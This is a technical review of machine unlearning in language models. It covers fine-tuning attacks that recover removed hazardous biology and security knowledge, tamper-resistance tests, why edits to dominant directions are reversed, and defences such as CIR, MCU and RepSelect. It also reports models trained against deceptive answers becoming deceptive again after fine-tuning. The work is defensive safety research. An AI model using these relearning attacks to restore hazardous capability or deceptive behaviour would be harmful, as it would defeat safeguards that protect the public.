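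A single unlearning request usually caused reversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. For example, gradient ascent with a Kullback–Leibler retain term lowered the accuracy of the language model Yi-6B on the forget set from 78.9 per cent to between 66.2 and 71.0 per cent, depending on the settings. Fine-tuning returned it to about 77 per cent. Under a series of requests, some models collapsed but recovered almost completely, so a collapsed model can still hold the knowledge it was meant to lose. Others never regained either the forgotten knowledge or their general ability. One model appeared to achieve the ideal outcome, in which forgetting is irreversible but general ability survives.

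This fine-tuning used the forget set, so the model could have learned some of the knowledge again rather than recovered it. Retain data and unrelated data also restored the knowledge, but more slowly than forget data. Xu, Yue and colleagues limited the amount of fine-tuning to the size of the forget set, so "irreversible" applies only up to that amount.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

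If fine-tuning reverses unlearning so easily, developers can try to train the model against it. One approach is sharpness-aware training. NPO tends to leave a model at a sharp minimum of its loss, where a small change to the weights is enough to undo the forgetting, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* explains. Sharpness-aware training minimises the highest forget loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

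minimise over θ: the maximum of L_forget(θ + ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

This protects the model against small changes in any direction, but an attacker can keep fine-tuning until the weights have moved further than ρ. Xiao and colleagues found that sharpness-aware training reduced relearning only slightly and inconsistently, and often weakened the model's general ability. Methods that keep the edit out of the largest components, such as CIR and MCU, did much better in the same study.

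Tamper-resistant training simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the simulated attacks fail. TAR, the best-known method, did badly in two later comparisons. When Siddiqui and colleagues applied it to classifiers that had already been through unlearning, it added no resistance. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, ranked it last of 11 language models. They score a model throughout fine-tuning instead of only at the end:

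TRI = ∫ S(t) C(t) dt

Here S is the error rate on WMDP biology questions after t steps of fine-tuning, C is the average accuracy on three general tests, and the length of the run is scaled to 1. Because S is multiplied by C, a model that fails at everything gets a low score.

The TAR model's average error rate on WMDP was 92 per cent, above the 75 per cent expected from guessing, and its average accuracy on the general tests was 14 per cent. It had evidently stopped answering properly, so the high error rate is not good evidence of safety. Its TRI in the ranking was 0.145. A model defended instead by latent adversarial training, which disturbs the hidden states during training, scored 0.321. An undefended model of the same size but a slightly newer version scored 0.316, a negligible difference with 100 questions per benchmark.

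Phi-3 Mini, a small model without any of these defences, had the highest TRI score, 0.358. TRI combines ignorance of hazardous topics with general ability, so a model that knew little hazardous biology to begin with can outrank one that resists relearning. It is useful for choosing which model to release, but it doesn't isolate the effect of unlearning.

Defences can also look strong because the attack was weak. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's representations of harmful text. After an extensive search over fine-tuning settings, they recovered as much accuracy from the RepNoise model as from the original model. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained two reasoning models, QwQ and R1, to resist relearning deceptive answers. A test that stopped after fine-tuning on ten examples of the forgotten behaviour would have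 counted both models as successes, with QwQ giving deceptive answers about 4 per cent of the time. After 25 examples, QwQ did so about 85 per cent of the time. R1 held up better, at 24 per cent in one run, about half the rate without the defence.

*Not All Change Is Damage* (Li et al., October 2026) offers more encouraging evidence. It adds a training stage, update-matched unlearning, after ordinary unlearning. With Llama 3.2 3B, this stage reduced recovery on WMDP and MUSE under both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. The model also became better at learning a new task, classifying news articles, so the improvement doesn't come from making the model hard to train in general. On TOFU, the advantage persisted when the attacker could change every weight, although recovery still grew as the attacker used more of the target data.

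### What a relearning test should report

These experiments suggest a minimum standard for reporting a relearning test:

- The report should state the attack budget: how much data and training the attacker used, which weights could change, and how widely the experimenter searched for effective settings. The budget should increase until recovery levels off, as it does in the tests by Sondej and colleagues. They also tried an adaptive attack, in which the attacker imitates the defence's own SVD, and found it weaker than ordinary fine-tuning.
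- The main result should be the worst checkpoint of the run, since recovery can peak early and then decline. The experimenter should select the control's checkpoint in the same way, because the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. In Deeb and Roger's test, with two sets of 157 questions, the margin of error is up to 5.5 percentage points.
- The fine-tuning data should come from several sources: part of the forget set, retain data, a mixture of the two, and unrelated text, including some in the same format as the forget set. Gradient ascent looked much safer on TOFU when the attacker had only forget data than when the attacker had only retain data.
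- A model that never learned the target should receive the same fine-tuning, and so should the original model. The never-trained model shows how much the attack teaches, and the original shows how high the score could go. For knowledge from pretraining there is often no never-trained model, so the experimenter should at least check that T gives no clue to V and repeat the test on invented facts. General ability needs measuring before and after the attack as well, because a collapsed model can pass for a resistant one.

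## Why changes to the largest components are easily reversed

Two papers from 2026 conclude that fine-tuning brings back forgotten facts because unlearning mostly changes a model's dominant components, the directions with the most variance, which fine-tuning easily restores. In May, Xiao and colleagues measured how far unlearning moves activations along each direction and how much of that movement fine-tuning reverses. In June, Sondej and colleagues measured how much the same directions matter for harmless text and for an attacker.

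### Change and recovery along each direction

Xiao and colleagues ran their computer-security forget set through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the MLP output at every token in each of the 32 layers. They subtracted the mean and decomposed the result into 4,096 directions per layer. The first few held most of the variance, and the rest formed a long tail. They found the same pattern with only a quarter of the forget set.

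They then compared the activations before unlearning (h₀), after unlearning (hᵤ) and after fine-tuning (hᵣ) along these fixed directions. The change ratio of a direction vₖ is its share of all the movement that unlearning caused:

change ratioₖ = |⟨hᵤ − h₀, vₖ⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨hᵤ − h₀, vⱼ⟩|

If unlearning moves an activation by 6, 3 and 1 units along three directions, those directions have change ratios of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. After gradient ascent, the dominant directions had by far the largest ratios.

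The recovery ratio is the share of a direction's movement that fine-tuning reverses:

recovery ratioₖ = ⟨hᵤ − hᵣ, vₖ⟩ / ⟨hᵤ − h₀, vₖ⟩

Suppose an activation's coordinate along a direction is 10 at first, 2 after unlearning and 9.6 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning has reversed 7.6 of the 8 units of change caused by unlearning, or 95 per cent. In the experiment, fine-tuning often reversed more than 90 per cent of the change along dominant directions, and much less along minor ones.

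Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern with NPO, RMU and MLP breaking. It also appeared when they unlearned with LoRA at ranks from 8 to 64, so it doesn't depend on training all the weights.

The change ratio can make unlearning look more selective than it is. If unlearning shrank every coordinate by 10%, a coordinate of 10 would move by 1 and a coordinate of 0.1 by 0.01. The dominant direction would have a change ratio a hundred times larger, although both coordinates shrank by the same fraction. The recovery ratio is also unreliable for a direction that unlearning barely moved, because the ratio's denominator is close to zero.

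Neither ratio measures how many answers fine-tuning recovers. Fine-tuning might restore a dominant direction because the model uses it to produce fluent text, without restoring any particular fact. The best evidence of a link between restoring dominant directions and recovering answers is that fine-tuning recovers fewer answers when the unlearning method avoids editing those directions.

### Why dominant directions recover faster

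Xiao and colleagues support these observations with two theorems. The first is that the average squared movement along a direction during unlearning is roughly proportional to that direction's variance, σ², so movement along a direction with a hundredth of the variance is about a tenth as large. This is because the gradients of the unlearning loss depend on the activations, so they vary most in the directions where the activations vary most.

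The second theorem gives the share of the movement that returns after T steps of fine-tuning:

recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

The constant c depends on the step size and on how strongly the loss responds to the layer's output.

A single linear layer shows where the formula comes from. Suppose unlearning has changed the layer's weights by an amount e along one input direction, and an input has the coordinate a along it. The output is then wrong by ea. If the loss is half the squared error, e²a²/2, its gradient with respect to e is ea², which averages to σ²e over many inputs, where σ² is the average of a². A gradient step of size η therefore multiplies the remaining change by 1 − ησ². After T small steps, about exp(−ησ²T) of the change is left. Directions with larger inputs recover faster because the same error produces a larger gradient there.

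Suppose cσ²T = 3 for a dominant direction, and a minor direction has a hundredth of the variance:

| Fine-tuning steps | Recovery along the dominant direction | Recovery along the minor direction |
|---|---|---|
| T | 95% | 3% |
| 10T | almost 100% | 26% |
| 100T | almost 100% | 95% |

The formula alone therefore predicts only a delay, which an attacker with a hundred times the compute would overcome. That may be feasible when the fine-tuning set is a few hundred sentences. The formula also assumes ordinary gradient descent. An attacker could instead use Muon, an optimiser that takes roughly equal steps along all directions of the gradient, and this might remove much of the delay.

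Xiao and colleagues have a further argument for why minor directions should stay changed even under long fine-tuning. They split an activation's coordinate along a direction into a part that texts on the same topic share and a part specific to each text. Let ρ be the shared part's fraction of the variance. In a batch of B texts, the ratio of useful signal to noise in the fine-tuning gradient is about

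√(Bρ / (1 − ρ))

With 16 texts, the signal is 12 times as large as the noise when ρ = 0.9, but only 0.4 times as large when ρ = 0.01, because the gradients from different texts then mostly cancel out. The paper assumes that ρ is close to 1 for dominant directions and close to 0 for minor ones, and concludes that no amount of fine-tuning on related text can reliably restore the minor ones.

That conclusion is too strong unless ρ is exactly zero. With ρ = 0.01 and 1,600 texts, the signal is four times the noise. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who has the forgotten texts, which supply the text-specific part directly.

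Both theorems rely on a linear approximation, in which a small change to the weights produces a proportional change in the activations, equally in all directions. This is exact only for an infinitely wide network. Xiao and colleagues consider it reasonable for modest edits, and note that larger ones would ruin the model's general ability. However, some of their own edits were larger, such as the RMU edit that damaged the biology model's general knowledge. For RMU, the first theorem also assumes that the target vector is short compared with the dominant activations, but RMU often needs a long one to disrupt them. The theory therefore supports the order in which directions recover better than it supports the exact percentages.

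### Overlap with harmless text and with the attacker

Sondej and colleagues started from the inputs to the MLPs instead of the outputs. They decomposed the activations from their biology forget set and measured how much of the forget and retain variance lay along each direction. These are the results for layer 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, with the last row calculated from the others:

| Components, ranked on the forget set | Share of forget variance | Share of retain variance | Forget share divided by retain share |
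|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19.3% | 4.5% | 4.3 |
| 11–30 | 9.4% | 3.6% | 2.6 |
| 31–100 | 14.0% | 6.3% | 2.2 |
| 101–300 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 1.8 |
| 301–400 | 5.0% | 3.6% | 1.4 |
| All others | 35.1% | 72.2% | 0.5 |

The top 50 components hold roughly a tenth of all retain-set variance. The paper states 36.4 per cent, but the table implies that this is a share of the variance within the top 400 components, because the top 100 hold only 14.4 per cent of the total. A tenth is a large share for 50 directions out of thousands, so changing one of them disturbs the model's processing of harmless text far more than changing a typical minor direction.

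Sondej and colleagues go further and call the top directions shared and the lower ones specific to the forget set. But in the last column, the top ten components favour the forget set most, which suggests the opposite. These components may represent the broad subject. The researchers found that these directions make the words "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks" more likely. Such a direction separates texts about disease from other biology without containing any hazardous detail, and the model would also use it to answer a doctor's questions.

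The evidence that minor components hold the details is mixed. In one model, the 400th component responded most to sentences about a technique for a named virus strain. In another model, the sentences that most activated the 400th component included the textbook fact that a bacterium causes whooping cough, while the second component responded to sentences about the functions of particular viral proteins.

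The researchers also measured where each weight change ΔW falls. With the top 50 directions as the columns of V₅₀ and the top 400 as the columns of V₄₀₀, the share is

‖ΔW V₅₀‖² / ‖ΔW V₄₀₀‖²

An update spread evenly over the 400 directions would score 12.5 per cent. On Llama 3.1 8B, a simulated attacker who fine-tuned for 50 steps on forget data scored 34 per cent, and four unlearning methods, including gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, scored 33 to 41 per cent. RepSelect, which avoids the top directions, scored about 6 per cent. On Qwen3.5-9B, the attacker and the four methods scored 50 to 62 per cent.

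Unlearning and fine-tuning overlap in this way largely because both use gradients from similar texts, and those gradients are large wherever the input activations are large. But the overlap is moderate. About a third of the attacker's measured update on Llama fell within the top 50 directions, and on the smaller Llama 3.2 3B only 17 to 27 per cent did, depending on the layer. The measure also covers only a layer's inputs. Two updates can respond to the same input directions but change the output differently, and then one doesn't undo the other.

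### What the diagnosis implies for SEMU

Sendera and colleagues designed SEMU to train only within the top singular directions of the forget gradient. RepSelect decomposes the same kind of gradient but damps its top directions. If the diagnosis holds for SEMU, fine-tuning should reverse its edits quickly, and the edits should disturb knowledge the model needs for other tasks.

This is an inference, because neither paper tested SEMU. Both studied language models, and Sendera and colleagues tested SEMU only on image models. Xiao and colleagues used low-rank edits in their LoRA experiments, as SEMU does, but they did not fix the directions in advance.

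In a closer test, Sondej and colleagues restricted the unlearning update to one band of singular directions at a time. They restricted both the inputs and the outputs of each layer, so an update in the top band has the same form as a SEMU edit, U_r R V_rᵀ. Updates in lower bands generally caused more forgetting before the fine-tuning attack, and the attack reversed less of it. The exception was the removal of abusive answers about animals from Qwen3.5-9B, where updates in the top bands seemed to cause more forgetting at first, but fine-tuning still reversed more of it. In this experiment, R came from a gradient update, whereas SEMU trains it by random relabelling.

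Sondej and colleagues also prove that if the attacker's total update is a multiple of the forget gradient, the share of it that falls within the top r singular directions equals the explained variance of those directions. With SEMU's threshold for explained variance, γ, set to 0.95, at least 95 per cent of such an attack would therefore fall within the directions that SEMU edits. This is an idealised case, because real fine-tuning takes many steps and its gradient changes along the way.

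A high threshold nevertheless weakens the case against SEMU, because it keeps minor directions too. Suppose a gradient has one singular value of 10 and a hundred singular values of 1. The large one accounts for half of the sum of squares, so γ = 0.5 keeps only that direction, while γ = 0.95 keeps it and 90 of the small ones. Sendera and colleagues used thresholds of 0.9 or more for image generators. According to the recovery formula, changes SEMU makes along the small directions should last longer. But keeping a direction only allows training to use it, and the gradient that trains R is still likely to be largest along the dominant directions.

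The inference that changes to the largest components are easily reversed also depends on the type of target. In an image classifier, a dominant direction may distinguish the forgotten class, in which case fine-tuning on other classes would probably not restore it. The inference is strongest for a low-threshold edit that removes a body of knowledge from a language model. An experimenter could test it by running SEMU at several thresholds, stopping each run at the same amount of damage, and comparing the relearning gaps.

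### Suppressors as a rival explanation

Unlearning may also be easy to reverse because it leaves the original knowledge in place and adds something that blocks it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, proposed this explanation and a way to measure it. They estimate a neuron's influence on an answer as its activation times the rate at which the answer's probability changes with that activation:

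A = h × ∂P/∂h

A neuron with an activation of 2 and a rate of 0.1 has an influence of +0.2, so it promotes the answer. With a rate of −0.1, it would suppress the answer equally strongly. Positive influences should shrink if unlearning removes a fact, while negative influences should grow if it hides the fact.

Yang and colleagues unlearned facts about celebrities from Llama 3.2 3B. With most methods, negative influence grew by more than positive influence shrank. The suppressing neurons were mainly in the query and key parts of attention, which determine how much each token draws on the others. When they decoded the middle layers after unlearning with gradient difference, the right answer ranked above a random wrong one only about 20 per cent of the time in some layers. A model that didn't know the answer would score 50 per cent, so something was suppressing the right answer.

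Fine-tuning on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised accuracy on the rest from zero to between 18 and 68 per cent, depending on the method. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions raised it to between 14 and 33 per cent. The questions had three options, so the second result is no better than guessing and is only weak evidence that harmless data restored the facts.

Li, Li and colleagues argued in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (September 2026) that the suppressors are parameters that were dormant until unlearning activated them. Their method, FDCU, strongly reduces updates to any weight that did not originally promote the harmful output. After fine-tuning, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5-3B refused fell from 91.0 to 88.6 per cent with this restriction, compared with a fall from 90.5 to 81.2 per cent without it.

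This suggests that blocking suppressors helps, but a random mask also limited the fall, from 82.1 to 79.6 per cent. CIR, an earlier method that filters out dominant directions but doesn't specifically target suppressors, ended at 89.5 per cent, slightly above FDCU. The results therefore don't favour one explanation over the other.

Both explanations could be true of the same edit. Shone and Dunlap found that gradient ascent and NPO suppress answers by strengthening neurons that are active on all text. The output of these neurons probably lies along directions common to all text, which are likely to be dominant. A suppressor in attention could also show up in the measurements by Xiao and colleagues, because the MLPs process attention's output.

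An experimenter could compare these explanations by undoing different parts of an unlearning edit in two copies of the model. In the first copy, they would undo only the part of the weight change that lies along dominant directions, and in the second, only the changes to weights that had become suppressors. The two reversals should be equal in size and not overlap, since undoing more of any edit is likely to bring back more answers. If the first copy recovers more of the forgotten answers, the dominant directions matter more than the suppressors, and vice versa.

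A second test would be to measure influence again after fine-tuning. If unlearning weakens the neurons that promote an answer, their positive influence should fall during unlearning and return during fine-tuning. If it only adds suppressors, the positive influence should stay roughly constant, while the negative influence rises during unlearning and falls during fine-tuning.

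## Methods that keep the edit out of the largest components

If fine-tuning mainly restores the largest components, an unlearning edit should last longer when it doesn't change them. Researchers have built several methods on this idea. Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), from 2025, removes the largest components from the activations and gradients that make up each weight update. Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) removes them from the vectors that enter the loss. RepSelect shrinks them in a single gradient summed over the whole forget set.

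### CIR: cleaning each weight update

CIR grew out of eight months of experiments that mostly failed. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a June 2025 account by the same team, lists dozens of ideas, such as switching off neurons that are active only on forget texts. Nearly all raised the loss on the forget set, but fine-tuning usually restored the knowledge almost immediately. One of the few things that helped was avoiding damage instead of repairing it afterwards. The team's method at that time changed a weight only if the step that unlearned the target also improved the model on retain examples.

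Filtering weights one at a time still lets the update damage other knowledge. Sondej and Yang tested this by unlearning the fact that Paris is the capital of France. When they filtered individual weights, the update disrupted a fact about Madrid 33 per cent as much as it disrupted a reworded version of the Paris fact. When they filtered whole rows and columns of the weight matrix, the figure fell to 5 per cent. Rows and columns work better because a single token's gradient is the outer product gaᵀ, so an entry of the input activation a that carries shared content affects a whole column, and an entry of the output gradient g affects a whole row.

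A single entry can take part in representing many things at once, so CIR removes directions instead of entries:

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the input activation and output gradient of each MLP weight matrix at every token.
2. Compute the mean activation, subtract it, and find the leading directions of what remains. Do the same for the gradients.
3. On the next pass, remove the mean direction m from each activation, then the leading directions v₁ to v_k:

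a′ = a − ⟨a, m⟩m

a″ = a′ − ⟨a′, v₁⟩v₁ − … − ⟨a′, v_k⟩v_k

4. Clean the output gradient in the same way to get g″, and change the weights in proportion to g″a″ᵀ.
5. Recompute the directions after every pass, because they drift as the weights change.

The forget activations in the earlier example, (3, 1) and (3, −1), have the mean direction (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so an update built from them doesn't affect the benign activation (3, 0). In Llama 3.1 8B, Sondej and Yang removed 24 components from the activations and 36 from the gradients. Any number from 12 to 48 worked about as well. Unlearning 112 biology facts took about four minutes on one GPU, not counting evaluations.

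Tuning runs on computer security show how much the CIR filter contributes. Each run edited layers 6 to 12 and stopped at the same small amount of damage. The model was then fine-tuned on other security facts. Accuracy after this attack was 57.2 per cent with the Circuit Breakers objective alone, 43.7 per cent with CIR added, and 37.4 per cent when MLP breaking also replaced Circuit Breakers.

The headline results are harder to interpret. Sondej and Yang report that CIR's reduction in accuracy after the attack was over 30 times that of Circuit Breakers, even though they allowed Circuit Breakers to do 30 times as much damage. Their NeurIPS 2025 version gives a ratio of 30 for biology but only 6 for computer security. These ratios are unstable because Circuit Breakers' lasting reduction is close to zero. If CIR lowers accuracy by 30 points, the ratio is 30 when Circuit Breakers lowers it by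 one point and 6 when Circuit Breakers lowers it by five.

Sondej and Yang also found that forgetting achieved before unlearning began to damage the model survived the fine-tuning attack, but much of the later forgetting did not. In 50 unlearning runs, they recorded the accuracy on hazardous questions when the retain loss had risen by 0.1 per cent, then kept unlearning. The attack brought accuracy back up to that level at most. They picked 0.1 per cent because it was the highest threshold for which the pattern held, so the exact figure may not carry over to other models.

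Some of the recovery may come from fine-tuning teaching the model to prefer long answers, rather than from restored knowledge. The right answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the 21 security questions where the attack raised accuracy, and in one of the seven where it didn't, though seven questions make a very small comparison group.

### MCU: cleaning the loss

Xiao and colleagues apply the filter at a different point. MCU computes the mean activation μ on the forget set and the leading K − 1 directions of the centred activations. It then removes all K directions from any vector h:

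P(h) = h − ⟨h, v₀⟩v₀ − ⟨h, v₁⟩v₁ − … − ⟨h, v_{K−1}⟩v_{K−1}, where v₀ = μ/‖μ‖

Strictly, this formula is an exact projection only if the mean is perpendicular to the other directions, which centring does not guarantee.

The loss then uses P(h) in place of h. For MLP breaking it becomes:

L = average over forget tokens of max(0, ⟨P(h), P(h₀)⟩) / ‖P(h₀)‖²

Suppose the original output is h₀ = (10, 1) and the first entry lies along the dominant direction. The ordinary MLP-breaking loss is (10h₁ + h₂)/101, so reducing the first entry lowers the loss ten times as much as reducing the second by the same amount. With MCU, the loss is just h₂, so changing the first entry doesn't lower it.

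Xiao and colleagues tested MCU with and without CIR on Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on four fifths of the facts and measured its accuracy on the remaining fifth. The original model scored 57.6 per cent on security, 64.0 on biology and 68.4 on dates.

| Configuration | Security: MMLU | Security: after unlearning | Security: after fine-tuning | Biology: after fine-tuning | Dates: after fine-tuning |
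|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 49.8 | 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 | 47.6 | 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| MLP breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 | 58.8 | 51.5 |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 | 57.5 | 49.5 |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 | 29.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 | 26.4 | 30.9 |
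| MLP breaking + CIR + sharpness-aware training | 65.3 | 26.2 | 28.5 | 31.4 | 36.9 |

CIR accounts for most of the improvement. Adding it to MLP breaking lowered security accuracy after the attack from 55.8 to 37.2 per cent and raised the MMLU score almost to the original model's 65.1. When Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU alone, security accuracy after the attack fell only from 54.6 to 53.9 per cent. Without CIR, MCU made a large difference only on dates.

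This is probably because MCU filters only the gradient, not the input activations. The gradient at a layer's output no longer points along the dominant directions, but the weight change is still that gradient times the raw input activation, which contains a lot of shared content. CIR filters the input activations too. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that MCU does not strictly confine the weight change to the minor components.

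Sharpness-aware training did little for the older objectives, but when combined with CIR it beat MCU on security, though it did worse on biology and dates. Several kinds of extra protection may work once CIR has cleaned the update.

On top of CIR and MLP breaking, MCU cut the relearning gap on security from 17.0 points to 5.7. Half of that reduction comes from the low starting score of the model without MCU. It began at 20.2 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so part of its rise was a return to chance. Xiao and colleagues therefore also compared models with nearly the same accuracy after unlearning, 23.6 and 23.9 per cent. Fine-tuning raised the one without MCU to 38.9 per cent and the one with MCU to 32.6 per cent. MCU still reduced relearning in this comparison, but it needed about twice as many training steps to reach the same starting point.

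### Does it matter which directions MCU removes?

Removing any 32 directions from the loss might make unlearning last longer, whether or not they are the dominant ones. Xiao and colleagues checked this by removing equal numbers of top, middle and random directions, always on top of CIR and MLP breaking. They removed 32 directions for security and 8 for biology:

| Directions removed from the loss | Security: after unlearning | Security: after fine-tuning | Biology: after unlearning | Biology: after fine-tuning |
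|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| Mean and top directions (MCU) | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| Middle directions | 19.6 | 36.9 | 22.5 | 29.3 |
| Random directions | 19.9 | 37.6 | 21.6 | 29.7 |

Removing middle or random directions worked about as well as removing none. This is the study's most direct evidence that the edit should avoid the dominant directions.

The evidence is stronger for security than for biology. The biology test set has only about 29 questions, so one question changes accuracy by about 3.5 points, more than the difference between MCU and the alternatives. Biology accuracy after the attack also varied widely with K. It was 36.7 per cent when K was 2, worse than without MCU, and 24.3 per cent when K was 4.

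The comparison also mixes two changes, since only the MCU row removes the mean. On security, removing only the mean and one other direction gave 32.4 per cent accuracy after the attack, almost as good as removing 32 directions, so the first two provide nearly all the benefit. Leaving the mean in place made no difference on security, but on biology it raised accuracy after the attack to 35.4 per cent.

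MCU also did well in two further experiments. On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, it reduced the relearning gap on all three data sets, though in some cases by less than half a point. Xiao and colleagues also built an attack that trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations. The attack raised security accuracy from 19.1 to 35.8 per cent with CIR alone, but only from 25.8 to 28.7 per cent when CIR was combined with MCU. It is more a stress test than a realistic threat, because anyone with the original model has no need to repair the unlearned one.

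### RepSelect: damping one summed gradient

Sondej and colleagues simplified CIR's procedure and made it work from the weight gradient alone, which saves storing activations. RepSelect changes the weights only once:

1. Train a temporary LoRA adapter on the forget set for one pass, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour more readily.
2. With the adapter switched on, run the forget set through the model and add up the gradient for each MLP weight matrix, without changing the weights.
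3. Discard the adapter.
4. Find the top 512 singular directions of each summed gradient and damp them, on both the input and the output side.
5. Subtract a multiple of the damped gradient from the weights.

The method uses an adapter because a model may have a harmful tendency that it doesn't normally show. Without the adapter, the gradient could target harmless behaviour. Leaving it out made no difference for WMDP, where the model gives the hazardous answers by default, but reduced the improvement on the other data sets by 14 to 66 per cent.

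The damping formula for the input side is:

a′ = a − Σᵢ (1 − λ_min/λᵢ) ⟨a, vᵢ⟩ vᵢ

The sum runs over the top 512 directions vᵢ, λᵢ is the singular value of vᵢ, and λ_min is the smallest of these 512 singular values. The formula multiplies the component of a along each of these directions by λ_min/λᵢ. This almost removes the components along the largest directions and leaves those along the 512th and all lower directions unchanged.

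If a gradient has singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1, damping all four directions on one side multiplies them by 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, so every singular value becomes 1. Choi and colleagues use this equal weighting in their spectral step. RepSelect damps the other side too, which changes the values to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. It therefore reverses the gradient's ranking within the top 512 directions.

Without damping, the update failed to unlearn within the damage limit. Damping both sides worked better than damping one. Using more than 128 directions made little difference. More passes through the data gave stronger forgetting at first but weaker forgetting after an attack, so Sondej and colleagues settled on one update. A developer can also save a single update and try it at several strengths without recalculating it.

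### What the 4-to-40-fold claim means

Sondej and colleagues tested RepSelect on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which has 15.7 billion parameters but uses only 2.4 billion for each token. The five data sets covered hazardous biology, computer security, facts about famous people, abusive answers about animals, and sycophancy. Every method got 30 tuning runs per model and data set and had to stay within the same damage limit, a divergence of 0.01 on Wikipedia text. The attacker then fine-tuned the model for ten passes on separate harmful examples, and the score was the highest answer probability during the attack.

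In all 15 combinations, RepSelect produced a lasting drop in answer probability that was 4 to 40 times larger than that of the best of five older methods, with a median of 10. Sondej and colleagues reported a range of 4 to 50 times in an earlier abstract for the ICML 2026 conference, which covered two data sets and four models.

The absolute numbers for hazardous biology in Llama 3.1 8B are more informative. They show the average probability, in per cent, that the model gives each token of the right answer:

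| Test | Original model | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.0 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuning on other hazardous facts | 16.8 | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary biology text | 16.6 | 14.2 | 2.1 |
| Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text | 16.3 | 13.7 | 2.0 |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | 14.7 | 14.0 | 1.9 |
| Rounding the weights to 8 bits | 16.2 | 13.8 | 2.0 |

After the strongest attack, RepSelect was still 13 points below the original model, compared with 2 points for NPO. MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.2 points. Rounding the weights, which reverses some other unlearning methods, recovered none of the removed capability.

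The difference was smaller when the edited model had to write out an answer after the attack. Its answers contained 16.9 per cent of the reference answers' words, compared with 28.3 per cent for the original model and 25.2 per cent for the best older method. Even a wrong answer on the same subject will share some words with the right one, but Sondej and colleagues don't report the overlap for a model that never learned the facts.

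A second adaptive attack removes the top 512 directions entirely and trains only in the rest. Like the attack that imitates RepSelect's damping, it was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning, reaching 2.7 per cent instead of 3.8. Knowing where the edit is does not seem to help an attacker much, perhaps because gradients in the remaining directions are weak and differ from fact to fact.

The prompting test placed five solved examples before each question. NPO's biology score rose from 13.9 to 51.1 per cent, about the same as the original model's, while RepSelect's rose from 0.0 to 0.1. The paper's table labels this score as accuracy. If that label is right, 0.1 per cent is suspiciously low, because a model guessing among four options would score 25. The edited model would have to be avoiding the right answers or failing to answer in the expected form. An appendix instead describes the score as the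 probability of the answer's text, which would make a value near zero less surprising.

Sondej and colleagues tuned separate models for the prompting test, so the results don't show that a single edited model would do this well on both tests. On animal abuse, before any attack, the version tuned against prompts gave harmful answers a probability of 0.0 per cent, while the version tuned against fine-tuning gave them 12.8 per cent.

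### Tendencies come back

RepSelect removes facts much more effectively than tendencies. In Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the probability of abusive answers about animals only from 15.6 to 12.8 per cent, and a fine-tuning attack then raised the probability to 17.8 per cent, above its original level. In Qwen3.5 9B, the probability fell from 12.8 to 9.0 per cent, then rose to 18.3 per cent after the attack.

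The original model also becomes more abusive under this fine-tuning, so RepSelect still has an advantage. Sondej and colleagues put this advantage at 13 per cent per token, and point out that over a 50-token answer this leaves 0.1 per cent of the original probability (0.87⁵⁰). That figure applies only to one exact answer, and a model can be abusive in many other words, so abusive answers as a whole have not become a thousand times rarer. Fine-tuning almost completely reversed the older methods on animal abuse, so RepSelect's lasting drop there is many times larger than theirs even though it is modest.

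Sondej and Yang expected this weakness when they introduced CIR. Unlike the details of a hazardous fact, a tendency such as deceptiveness appears in every example, so its direction may be one of the largest. A method that filters the largest directions out of the edit would then protect the tendency from removal.

It is also less clear what removing a tendency would mean. A commenter on *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* argued that ordinary training that penalises bad behaviour is already enough if the aim is only to stop the model behaving badly. If the aim is to stop it relearning the behaviour, it is hard to say what information the weights would have to lose. The researchers replied that they were aiming for something in between, a model that resists low-effort attacks. Fine-tuning still undid their first attempt to remove a tendency to make threats, though more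 slowly than with the older method.

### Decomposing the retain gradient instead

Sondej and colleagues now recommend changing RepSelect to apply the SVD to the retain-set gradient instead of the forget-set gradient, and to divide by λᵢ² instead of λᵢ when damping.

If an edit moves the weights by xᵢ along direction i, the forget loss changes by about gᵢxᵢ, where gᵢ is the forget gradient along that direction. The damage to harmless text is about sᵢxᵢ², where sᵢ is the direction's variance on the retain set. For a fixed total damage, the edit that changes the forget loss most has xᵢ proportional to gᵢ/sᵢ. If two directions have the same forget gradient but retain variances of 100 and 1, this edit moves 100 times further along the second. The new version divides by the squared singular values of the retain gradient because they approximate these variances.

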